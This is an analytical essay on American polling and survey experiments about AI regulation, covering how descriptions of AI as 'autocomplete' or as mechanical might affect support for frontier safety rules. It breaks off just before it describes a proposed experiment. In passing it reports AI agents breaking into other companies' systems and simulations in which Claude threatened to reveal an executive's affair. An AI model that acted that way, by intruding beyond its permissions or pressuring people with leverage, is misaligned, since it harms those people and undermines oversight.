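"Regulation" can mean anything from labels on chatbots to limits on training new models, so these answers don't show whether people want deployment rules or frontier rules. Questions that name a frontier rule also get majority support. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that finished on 20 September 2026, 55% said slowing down AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The rest were unsure or didn't answer. Ten days later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% would not.

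Support for the strictest rules depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such rules, found that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who accept a pause evidently prefer a milder measure when one is offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), also from an advocacy group, reports that 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

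### Did the 2026 incidents change opinion?

Between July and September 2026, Americans heard that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. If reassuring ideas about AI had been holding down support for rules, support should have risen after these events. The table compares answers from before the incidents with those from September and October.

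| Question | Earlier | September or October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | About the same (August 2025) | 62% |
| AI is moving too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63% (February 2026) | 64% |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% |
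| AI is a top-five issue for the president and Congress (Navigator) | 7% (December 2025) | 21% |

General attitudes barely moved after the incidents. Most of the growth in pessimism in Quinnipiac's polling came before them. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the figure was 11 points higher in March than in April 2025. The Reuters/Ipsos figure on humankind's future, reported in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, was already high a year earlier.

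The third row compares different pollsters. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's survey of 5,119 adults, in which 16% were unsure about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which nearly everyone chose an answer. The close match may therefore be partly luck, but there is no sign of a jump.

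Demand for regulation rose six points in ten months in Navigator's polling. In the Annenberg panel, it rose from 65% to 68% over four months, which was not statistically significant, but the interviews ended on 19 July, too early to reflect most of the news. The panel did detect a change in opinion on data centers, with opposition to new ones in respondents' own areas rising from 49% to 61% over the same period.

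The biggest change was in how much AI mattered to people. In Navigator's polling, the share who put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. The incidents probably contributed, and the midterm campaign, in which AI became a significant issue, may have too. If most people already thought AI was dangerous and under-regulated, they had little to learn from the summer's news except that the matter was urgent.

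### Perceived risk and trust

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed model of what predicts support. It uses the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which questioned 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. The researchers preregistered the survey's methods but not the hypotheses they later tested, so the results are less secure than those of a fully preregistered study.

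The model predicts two kinds of support, each an average of answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The first is support for slowing AI development, through public campaigns and government regulation. The second is support for bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on the development of sentience in AI. Both are frontier rules. The predictors were four scales:

- Perceived risk averages four statements, which say that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations.
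- Trust in AI covers chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing programs.
- Trust in government combines trust with the belief that governments have the power to regulate AI.
- Trust in AI companies includes whether the makers of LLMs put safety over profits.

The researchers also adjusted for age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI.

| Predictor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
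|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |

Each coefficient is the difference in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in that predictor when the others are held constant. A standard deviation of perceived risk was 1.62 points on the seven-point scale. Someone that much more worried than an otherwise similar person would on average score about 0.76 points higher on support for slowing AI and 0.96 points higher on support for bans.

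Demographics, politics and exposure to AI explained 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to 28% for slowing AI and 20% for bans, and adding perceived risk raised both to 46%. People who encountered AI more often were less supportive of slowing it down, but that association disappeared once the model included trust. They may be less supportive mainly because they trust the technology and the companies more.

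These are correlations from a single survey. Someone who dislikes AI in general may agree both that it is dangerous and that governments should ban it, without basing one view on the other. All the risk statements and almost all the policy statements were worded in the same direction, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would push the coefficients up. But other surveys also find that perceived risk and support go together. In Annenberg's winter survey, 83% of those who expected a very negative impact from AI said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which models survey answers as a network of probabilities, estimates that 59.8% of people who think current rules are not strict enough are strongly concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% of those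 who think the rules are appropriate. Even among people who call current regulation too strict, 72.9% support legal requirements for AI.

Age differences fit this pattern less well. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over. Yet Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), based on 1,002 registered voters interviewed in May, found that 69% of those under 30 called regulation extremely or very urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. Perhaps young people are less insistent on rules because many of them use AI or expect little from the government.

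Trust in government predicts support less strongly than Bullock and colleagues' full scale suggests, because two of the scale's three questions are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When the researchers used only the question about trust itself, the coefficients fell to 0.08 for both kinds of support. People can want the government to regulate AI without trusting it to do so well. In Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. When Navigator asked respondents to name the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% named independent experts outside government and industry, 33% a new federal agency, and 21% the AI companies.

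### Does knowing about AI make people less supportive?

The AIMS model doesn't measure how people think AI works or what they think it can do. A newer study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), comes closer to doing so. It surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States. After adjusting for age, education, income and other differences, people who saw AI as a risk were more supportive, as were people who knew more about it. Neither political ideology nor trust in government was associated with support.

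Respondents counted as knowledgeable if they got three factual questions right. The answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes, so someone could pass without knowing that an LLM predicts tokens, or fail while knowing it. This part of the study was also exploratory. Still, the finding counts against the idea that people want AI regulated because they don't know much about it. It is also consistent with the small survey by Travis M. described earlier, in which people who said they knew more about AI were about as concerned as everyone else.

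Lundgren and Tallberg also compared an elite, defined by high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, with everyone else. The elite gave safety less weight relative to innovation, although better-educated and richer people were more likely to agree that AI needs regulation. Wanting AI regulated is evidently different from wanting the rules to put safety first, so a belief about how AI works could affect one opinion without affecting the other.

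No published model seems to include the autocomplete belief, so its association with support can only be estimated indirectly. The belief could reduce support by lowering perceived risk, and could increase it by lowering trust in AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the AIMS coefficients are causal and that the belief lowers both perceived risk and trust by half a standard deviation. Support for slowing AI would then fall by about 0.38 points through risk and rise by about 0.14 through trust. The average would drop from 4.79 to about 4.55, still above the midpoint of 4. The rise through trust could be smaller among people who already distrust AI. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 76% said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever.

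### A hypothetical gap of 20 points

A different calculation puts a limit on how much the belief could matter to overall support. The gap in it is hypothetical. Suppose that the 28% of Searchlight's respondents who chose the prediction answer all hold the autocomplete view, and that they are 20 points less likely than everyone else to worry that the government will do too little. If support in that group is *s*, then

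0.28*s* + 0.72(*s* + 20) = 67

and *s* is 52.6. About 53% of the group would be on the side of more regulation, and about 73% of everyone else. Both groups would still have majorities. The gap would have to exceed 23.6 points before the group's majority disappeared. For comparison, Democrats and Republicans differed by 22 points in Annenberg's summer survey, so this would mean that a belief about word prediction divides Americans more sharply than party does.

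The effect on national support would be smaller. If everyone in the group came to agree with the rest, overall support would rise from 67% to about 73%. If only 10% of Americans held the view, the same 20-point gap would put support among them at 49%, but bringing them all into agreement with the rest would raise overall support by only two points. These calculations do not show that the gap exists. If people who know how chatbots work are instead 10 points more supportive than others, as the knowledge result might suggest, support would be about 74% among them and 64% among the rest.

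Researchers could use Searchlight's public dataset to replace the hypothetical gap with a measured one. Searchlight asked the same people how ChatGPT works and what they want from the government, but no one appears to have published a cross-tabulation of the two questions. It would compare about 640 people who chose the prediction answer with about 1,660 who didn't, so a gap of more than about five points should be distinguishable from sampling error.

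Guessing would shrink the measured gap. If 10% of the sample knew the answer and another 18% guessed it, a true gap of 20 points between those who knew and everyone else would show up as only about seven. The comparison would also group people who dismiss AI with experts who fear it, so a better survey would ask separately whether AI merely predicts text and whether that limits what it can do.

### Support when something else is at stake

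People can agree that AI needs rules without giving anything up, so some pollsters ask them to choose between regulation and something else they value. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. In Fox News' May poll, voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation by 80% to 19%. In an earlier Fox News poll, from December 2025, 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to keep ahead of countries like China, as Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

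Lundgren and Tallberg tested the choice between safety and innovation more carefully. Each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Before choosing, respondents read similarly long descriptions of AI's benefits and risks. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. That preference was about four times as strong as their preference for government over firms or for international over national rules. Excluding pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, the split was roughly 60 to 40 in favor of safety. The preference is clear, but the margin is much narrower than in the American polls, partly because the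 sample included countries such as India and China, where the preference for safety was weak.

Americans also don't regard safety and competition as strict alternatives. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from the same week as the Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Respondents generally preferred slowing AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Two legislators could each quote one of these polls accurately and reach opposite conclusions about how much people care about the race with China. None of these questions involved respondents giving up something of their own, such as a cheaper service or a tool they use at work, so the polls can't show whether support would last if people had to make such sacrifices.

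Supporting AI regulation also doesn't mean ranking it as a top priority. In Fox News' poll, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But when Navigator's respondents had to pick five issues for the president and Congress, 21% included AI, about the same share as crime and taxes, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% health care. Allowing five choices made it easier for AI to be included than in the poll described by Jain, in which only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues.

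A popular rule can fail to become law when voters give it low priority, because politicians have little to fear from people who support the rule but vote on other issues. The parties also haven't given voters much of a choice on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on it, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. A campaign to correct the autocomplete description might make AI seem more important to some people, but most of those who already want more regulation would still care more about prices.

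### Jobs, privacy and other nearby harms

Much of the demand for rules comes from worries that don't depend on AI becoming powerful. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% thought it could put humankind's future at risk. Fewer voters saw competition from foreign workers (74%) or large corporations (73%) as a threat to workers. CBS News found that people who wanted the government to restrict AI were especially worried about jobs.

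A person can think of AI as autocomplete and still expect job losses, since employers can replace staff with a system that does the job worse. Economic worries unrelated to how AI works also affect attitudes to it. In Navigator's survey, 49% of people who were uneasy about their own finances or the national economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of those who were confident.

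In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% expected a negative effect on children's safety online, and 58% expected one on jobs. The privacy figure was almost identical among non-users, light users and heavy users. Heavy users are more optimistic than non-users about education and medical research, but their concern about privacy may help explain why most of them also want more regulation.

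Even when people think about AI harming humanity, many imagine a person being responsible. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said people using AI to do harm and 33% said autonomous AI agents. The claim that AI has no agency, as in Andreessen's essay, applies only to the worry about autonomous agents.

Fear of job losses or leaked data most naturally leads people to support rules on how AI is deployed, and fear of rogue agents to support rules on frontier AI, but people often want both. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said the government should make protecting workers a high priority, and about as many said the same about keeping AI under human control.

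## Experiments that change how AI is described

In surveys, people who see AI as dangerous tend to want more rules, but surveys alone can't show whether seeing AI differently would change what people want. Survey experiments can better test this because researchers randomly give people different texts and then ask everyone the same questions, so any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the texts. In the experiments so far, replacing human-like words with mechanical ones has changed opinion little, if at all, while texts that openly warn about AI have changed it in a single sitting. None of these experiments tests the phrase "just autocomplete".

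### Human-like and mechanical wording

Critics of anthropomorphic language argue that phrases such as "the model thinks" make people overestimate AI and can distort policy priorities. If they are right, mechanical wording should make AI seem less impressive and perhaps less frightening. In 2024 Nanna Inie, Stefania Druga, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender tested whether human-like descriptions of technical systems make people trust them more, and found that overall they did not. Bender is a prominent critic of such language and might have expected a different result.

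In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test. Between January and May 2026 they used Prolific to recruit Americans without a background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages drawn from three published articles, took a reading test and answered questions again. The researchers kept the 815 participants who got at least seven of the nine test questions right.

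Some participants read about LLMs and others about recommendation systems, the software that chooses what Netflix or Amazon shows each customer. The researchers edited each article into a human-like version and a mechanical version with the same factual content. In the human-like version of one article, LLMs "behave in ways" that mathematical theories rule out, and nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". In the mechanical version, they "exhibit patterns" that challenge the theories, and nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

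The questions produced 13 measures, which covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers did not ask whether people supported any rule, so their experiment can show whether wording changes perceived danger, but other evidence is needed to link that to support for regulation.

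### Reading the Bayes factors

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which, unlike ordinary significance tests, can provide evidence that there is no effect. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, one hypothesis was that wording has no effect, and the other was that it has some effect, in either direction, with small effects more likely than large ones. The researchers described the effect sizes they considered plausible with a bell curve centred on zero. Its standard deviation, τ, was an eighth of the width of the answer scale, or 0.5 on a five-point scale.

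If the observed difference between two groups is d, with standard error s, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is approximately

BF₀₁ = √(1 + τ²/s²) × exp[−(d²/2s²) × τ²/(τ² + s²)]

The square root is larger when the estimate is more precise. The exponential falls towards zero as the difference grows relative to its standard error. A BF₀₁ of 6 means the data are six times as likely if wording has no effect as if it has an effect of the assumed kind. For someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely, the probability of no effect is then six in seven. Hou and colleagues followed a common convention, in which values between 1/3 and 3 are inconclusive, those above 3 are moderate evidence, and those above 10 are strong evidence. The inverse, BF₁₀, measures the evidence for an effect.

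The table gives BF₀₁ for five of the 13 measures, comparing the human-like and mechanical versions.

| Measure | LLM articles | Recommendation systems | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society | 6.64 | 5.32 | 8.21 |
| Developer's responsibility for harm | 4.91 | 3.63 | 6.36 |
| How well safety testing works | 3.08 | 6.09 | 7.96 |
| Loss of human control | 1.94 | 4.88 | 7.14 |
| AI will match human teachers | 0.63 | 3.76 | 1.78 |

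For LLMs, seven of the 13 measures favoured no effect and six were inconclusive. For recommendation systems, ten favoured no effect and three were inconclusive. When the researchers combined the two technologies, 12 favoured no effect. No measure reached the threshold for an effect of wording.

Loss of control is the risk that matters most for frontier rules, and the result on it for LLMs was inconclusive. Average agreement with statements about losing control fell by 0.29 points among readers of the human-like version and by 0.41 among readers of the mechanical one. The falls themselves mean little, because the researchers used different, more extreme statements after the reading, such as "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". But both groups saw the same statements, so the gap of 0.12 points between them is informative. The published p-value of 0.122 implies a standard error of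 about 0.08. With these numbers, the formula gives a Bayes factor of about 2, close to the published 1.94.

Readers of the mechanical version ended up slightly less concerned, as people worried about complacency would predict. The data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from zero to nearly 0.3 points. If the gap is 0.3 points, people's answers typically vary by about a point, and the AIMS correlations between perceived risk and support are causal, then support for slowing AI would be about 0.2 points lower on a seven-point scale among people who read the mechanical wording. That would be a small effect, and the more likely values are smaller still.

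The evidence for no effect also depends on τ. When Hou and colleagues halved it, which assumes smaller effects from the start, the results still favoured no effect for only two of the 13 LLM measures and three of the 13 recommendation-system measures, and were inconclusive for the rest. They describe their conclusions as not very sensitive to this choice, which understates the change for both technologies. Their experiment makes large effects of wording unlikely, but there could easily be small ones.

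### What the warnings changed

Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group of 97 people articles about the dangers of AI to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind. The articles included a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. They also included a warning that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

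This group's rating of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor (BF₁₀) of about 147,000. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, with a BF₁₀ of 37. The researchers found moderate evidence that the warnings did not change how much people blamed users or developers for harm, or how far they expected AI to replace human workers.

The result for loss of control was again inconclusive, but I expect the warnings had more effect than the Bayes factor of 1.47 suggests. Hou and colleagues compared the group's answers before and after reading, but the statements participants rated afterwards were more extreme. Agreement fell by 0.14 points in the group that read the warnings and by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other four. The warnings therefore probably left readers more worried about losing control than a neutral article would have.

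Ratings of AI's impact on society rose by 0.13 points among readers of both versions of the neutral articles about LLMs. Explaining LLMs may make people slightly more positive about AI, whatever the wording. But the study had no group that read nothing, so the rise could also come from answering the same question twice.

The mechanical version is very different from calling AI "just autocomplete". Both versions included OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model, which compares the model's performance on difficult tests to that of PhD students. Hou and colleagues kept such content constant to isolate the effect of wording, whereas people who call AI autocomplete are usually denying that it has the abilities its makers advertise. The experiment shows that removing words like "thinks" doesn't reassure people much when everything else stays the same.

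The researchers also point out that participants read the articles only once, and that small effects could build up when people encounter the same language for years. Their sample was younger than the US population, and 43% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, while 26% were Republicans or leaned Republican.

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) varied how human-like an AI assistant was rather than how it was described. They had 1,256 people use the system for financial decisions and found that following its advice seemed less risky when it was more human-like, because people trusted it more. The study measured perceived risk to users' savings, not the danger of AI to society.

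### An assistant that chooses its own goals

The claim that AI has no aims of its own is easier to test than the whole autocomplete description. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and finds and summarises information. Pauketat also worked on the AIMS analysis described earlier.

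In one version, Corion "does not act independently from others in the world". When a cool breeze changed the room's temperature, it stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation. In the other version, Corion turned itself on when the breeze came, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. On a scale from 0 to 100, readers rated Corion's autonomy at 12 in the first version and 75 in the second.

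Other participants read that Corion was or wasn't sentient, meaning able to sense and feel. The sentient Corion felt "intense pleasure" at the breeze, while the non-sentient one felt nothing. Experiments 3 and 4 combined the two descriptions, so that Corion could be autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

The researchers then asked all participants how harmful AI in general may be, for example to themselves and to future generations, and whether they supported bans on certain advanced kinds of AI. The table shows effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Conventionally, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The values for experiments 3 and 4 are calculated from the published test statistics.

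| Experiment | Participants | Corion described as | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomous | +0.28 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| 2 | 256 | Sentient | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomous | +0.24 | Not significant |
| 3 | 741 | Sentient | Not significant | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomous | +0.11 | Not significant |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentient | Not significant | Not significant |

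Descriptions of an autonomous Corion made AI in general seem more harmful in all three experiments that tested them, by about half a point on a seven-point scale in Experiment 1. These descriptions never significantly changed support for bans, which was about the same whether people read about a machine that couldn't switch itself on or one that picked its own goals.

Perceived danger may still influence policy views. Within each experiment, people who thought AI more harmful were more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. In Experiment 1, the description raised perceived harm by 0.28, and the correlation was 0.51. If the association were entirely causal, support for bans should have risen by about 0.14, and it rose by 0.12. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.14 takes about 800 people per group, and Experiment 1 had fewer than 130.

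Experiment 4 had more than 700 people in each group, but its description raised perceived harm by only 0.11. The expected rise in support was therefore about 0.06, too small for even that experiment to detect. So the results don't settle whether worry drives support for rules. They do show that one description of one imaginary assistant changes general worry only a little, and support for bans by less than these experiments could measure. Pauketat and colleagues similarly suggest that describing one AI's capacities may have little effect on views about policy for AI as a whole.

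Describing AI as sentient raised support for bans in Experiment 2 but lowered it in Experiment 3. The researchers offer two explanations for the reversal. Experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT, when news about AI had changed. It also explicitly separated sentience from autonomy, which may have clashed with how people usually imagine a machine that can feel. Experiment 4, which removed the explicit labels and roughly doubled the sample, found no effect. Since it was by far the largest of the three, the best guess is that describing AI as sentient has little effect on support for bans.

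The bans were also unusual. One of the three statements called for a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", and another concerned the development of sentience in AI. A reader who found Corion unsettling might want companies to test such a system before release but see no reason to ban enhanced humans. Pauketat and colleagues did not ask about testing, approval before release or liability.

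### Explaining the mechanism

The published experiment with the closest thing to an autocomplete explanation may be *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used three videos, each under five minutes. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction, a conclusion and a short account of how LLMs learn from data. One presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and focused on the tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own.

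In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 470 Americans with no specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. They asked participants to what extent LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. People who had watched the companion video attributed more of these capacities to LLMs than the other groups. The machine and tool videos affected trust in LLMs and general feelings about them, but not beliefs about their mental capacities. The researchers repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people and found the same pattern.

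Explaining how LLMs work did not make them seem more mindless, perhaps because the typical member of the public already thinks of them that way. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the typical respondent thought it very unlikely that any AI had subjective experience. The companion video presented something people didn't already believe, and it changed their answers.

The machine video did help in the second study, where participants used LLM answers to look up facts. Those who had watched it were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. People who know roughly how an LLM writes may therefore be warier of its output, so an accurate explanation might increase some kinds of concern. Chen and colleagues studied beliefs, trust and reliance, and did not set out to measure support for regulation.

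### FrameWorks and the pattern-finding definition

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that researches how to talk about social issues, recommends that campaigners describe AI in mechanical terms. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises them to define AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data" and then add that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". These statements are close to the process and agency claims in the autocomplete description, although they cover all AI and don't mention words or text.

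The advice responds to four "mindsets", or habits of thought, that FrameWorks identified in its research on how the public thinks about AI:

- AI is an innovation, and new technology exists to make life easier, so people find it hard to think critically about its harms.
- AI is humanity's opponent, which will take people's jobs and make them lazy. People who think this way overlook how much humans do to build and run it.
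- AI is a consumer product, and the main social question is who can afford it.
- AI is objective, so when something goes wrong, a bad actor must have misused it. People then look for ways to control individuals and underestimate the need to regulate the industry.

The belief about bad actors fits Quinnipiac's finding that more people worry about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents. FrameWorks wants the public to think about companies, data and bias instead. In its view, people first need a plain definition of AI, because a definition that mentions data naturally leads people to ask where the data came from. It also says a definition corrects the idea that AI is an intelligent being that poses an existential threat, and helps people see it as something humans can control.

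The best evidence for that last effect comes from focus groups and interviews. FrameWorks held six online focus groups of six people each in August 2023, and interviewed 50 people in December 2022 and another 50 in August 2024. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over, but seemed reassured when they read that it has no consciousness. The discussion then moved from AI as an outside force to AI as a technology that people can control. FrameWorks does not report the same relief after the pattern-finding definition alone.

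Focus groups are useful for finding out how people reason, but they are a poor way to measure how many change their minds, especially when a moderator has just handed them a text. In a pilot survey of 250 people on Prolific, participants answered nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions and answered the same questions again. Afterward, 21% said that their understanding had changed. The definition closest to Bender's argument in these experiments, that AI "cannot make meaning or make predictions like humans can", was not among the two that worked best. Every participant read a definition, so the pilot can't separate the effect of reading one from the effect of answering the questions twice.

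### The result FrameWorks did not publish

FrameWorks also ran three large survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, with a total of 7,867 American adults. These did include control groups, whose members went straight to the questions. The other participants first had to spend at least 30 seconds on a short message. In the first wave, with 1,557 people, two of the six messages were the bare pattern-finding definition and the same definition with the statement about consciousness. Participants then rated their support for a list of policies, so the experiment tested whether a mechanical description of AI changes support for regulating it.

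The methods supplement that the FrameWorks Institute released in May 2026 contains graphs of four results, all about beliefs. For example, two messages about the people who build and run AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6% compared with the control group. A message that AI "amplifies" society's biases reduced the belief that AI is unbiased by about 4%. None of the graphs shows support for policies or the effect of a definition by itself. The institute wants to build support for regulation, so it would probably have published a large increase in support if it had found one. But that is a guess, and the lack of a graph doesn't help distinguish between no effect and a decrease.

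Most of the policies were deployment rules about data and bias. Participants rated limits on the data companies may collect, fines for companies that keep their AI data secret, independent audits of training data, and a requirement to get people's permission before using their personal data. In the second wave, FrameWorks added the right to sue companies whose AI products cause harm. One first-wave question resembled a frontier rule. It asked how far people supported halting AI at existing companies until an independent body had assessed its ethical impact and the companies had dealt with any concerns. But the assessment was to examine effects on human rights and vulnerable people, not the risk of a model escaping control. The first wave also began before the release of ChatGPT. Still, if FrameWorks published that wave's policy results or data, other researchers could learn something useful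 with almost no extra work.

### Does reassurance weaken the case for frontier rules?

FrameWorks warns that people who hear its recommended definition, that AI processes data and has no human awareness, may conclude that AI is free of human error. The institute therefore tells campaigners to explain, along with the definition, how people build AI and how bias gets into the data. It also found that the definition alone didn't teach people that AI can be biased.

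FrameWorks doesn't consider how its advice could hurt campaigns for rules on frontier AI. It treats fear of takeover as a misconception and counts it as a success when the fear recedes. That was a common view among people working on AI and social justice when the institute ran its focus groups in 2023. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they didn't need to be conscious to do it. Participants seem to have taken the statement that AI isn't aware as a reason to feel that people have AI under control. The statement may well be true, but it isn't a good reason to feel that way. If the message worked on the public as it did in the focus groups, it could weaken one of the main reasons people want models tested before release.

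FrameWorks can reasonably answer that its subject is the harm AI does to people through policing, health insurance and child welfare. It believes that fear of a robot uprising crowds out concern about these harms. The evidence for this is weak, however, and the Hoes and Gilardi study mentioned earlier counts against it. If that study is right, campaigners against biased algorithms gain little by easing fears of an AI takeover.

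A better argument for FrameWorks' position is that, after reading the definition, focus group participants began to feel that humans could decide how to use AI. Someone who sees AI as an unstoppable force may think regulating it is pointless, and might support rules more readily after learning that people choose the data, write the software and check the results. A mechanical description could therefore reduce support by lowering fear, but also increase it by making regulation seem possible. The first-wave questionnaire asked about both support for policies and confidence that the government could reduce bias in AI.

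### Messages that praise or criticise AI

People respond more when a message takes a side. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans a positive paragraph about AI and the environment, a negative one, or nothing. The positive group read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and that AI, energy policies and low-carbon power together could cut the buildings' carbon emissions by up to 90%. The negative group read that AI in every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland. Attributing the paragraph to a scientist or to the news made almost no difference.

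Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Compared with the control group, the positive message raised this rating by 20.5 points and the negative one lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, on a scale of the same length, moved much less. The negative message raised it by 5.4 points, from 41.7 in the control group (p = 0.027), and the positive message lowered it by 4.2 points (p = 0.069). The second result misses the usual 5% threshold, so it is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Both p-values are one-sided, which is legitimate because the researchers had registered their predictions in advance, but in a stricter two-sided test the negative message's effect would also narrowly miss the threshold.

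In both cases support for regulation moved by about a fifth as much as the belief about the environment. This is a useful guide to the likely effect of any message about AI. Brodeur and colleagues gave people specific figures on one subject and asked about a rule on that subject, yet support moved by only about 3% of the scale. An accurate account of next-word prediction is much less obviously relevant to whether a company should test its models before release.

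People who read the negative message also expected AI to be worse for humanity in general, by 10.5 points, although the message was only about electricity. The positive message had no such effect, perhaps because it described AI in buildings, while the negative one was about AI more broadly and mentioned ChatGPT by name. The experiment measured support for rules on energy and emissions, so it can't show directly what happens to support for safety rules.

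*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports experiments in which some Americans read about deceptive uses of AI in politics. They were more likely than the control group to support a complete stop to the development and use of AI, and to put safety before innovation in regulation. Even in the control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a ban. Human campaigners carried out the deception, so readers did not need to believe that AI has goals or a mind to become more willing to halt the technology.

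Hou and colleagues included their warnings partly because Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen had reported in the journal Science Communication in 2025 that framing affects Americans' support for developing AI.

Calling AI "just autocomplete" belittles a product that companies advertise as intelligent, so it resembles the negative messages that increased support for regulation. But it can also reassure, because people aren't afraid of autocomplete. A campaigner can use the description to criticise AI ("they are replacing your doctor with autocomplete"), and an investor can use it to calm people ("relax, it's autocomplete"). The listener's response may depend mostly on the rest of the sentence.

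### An experiment that would test the phrase

No published experiment seems to describe AI as "autocomplete", or as something that "predicts the next word", and then measure support for frontier safety rules. It would be fairly easy to run. The main difficulty is that the phrase combines several claims, so a comparison between people who read it and people who read nothing would not reveal which claim mattered. Four groups would separate them:

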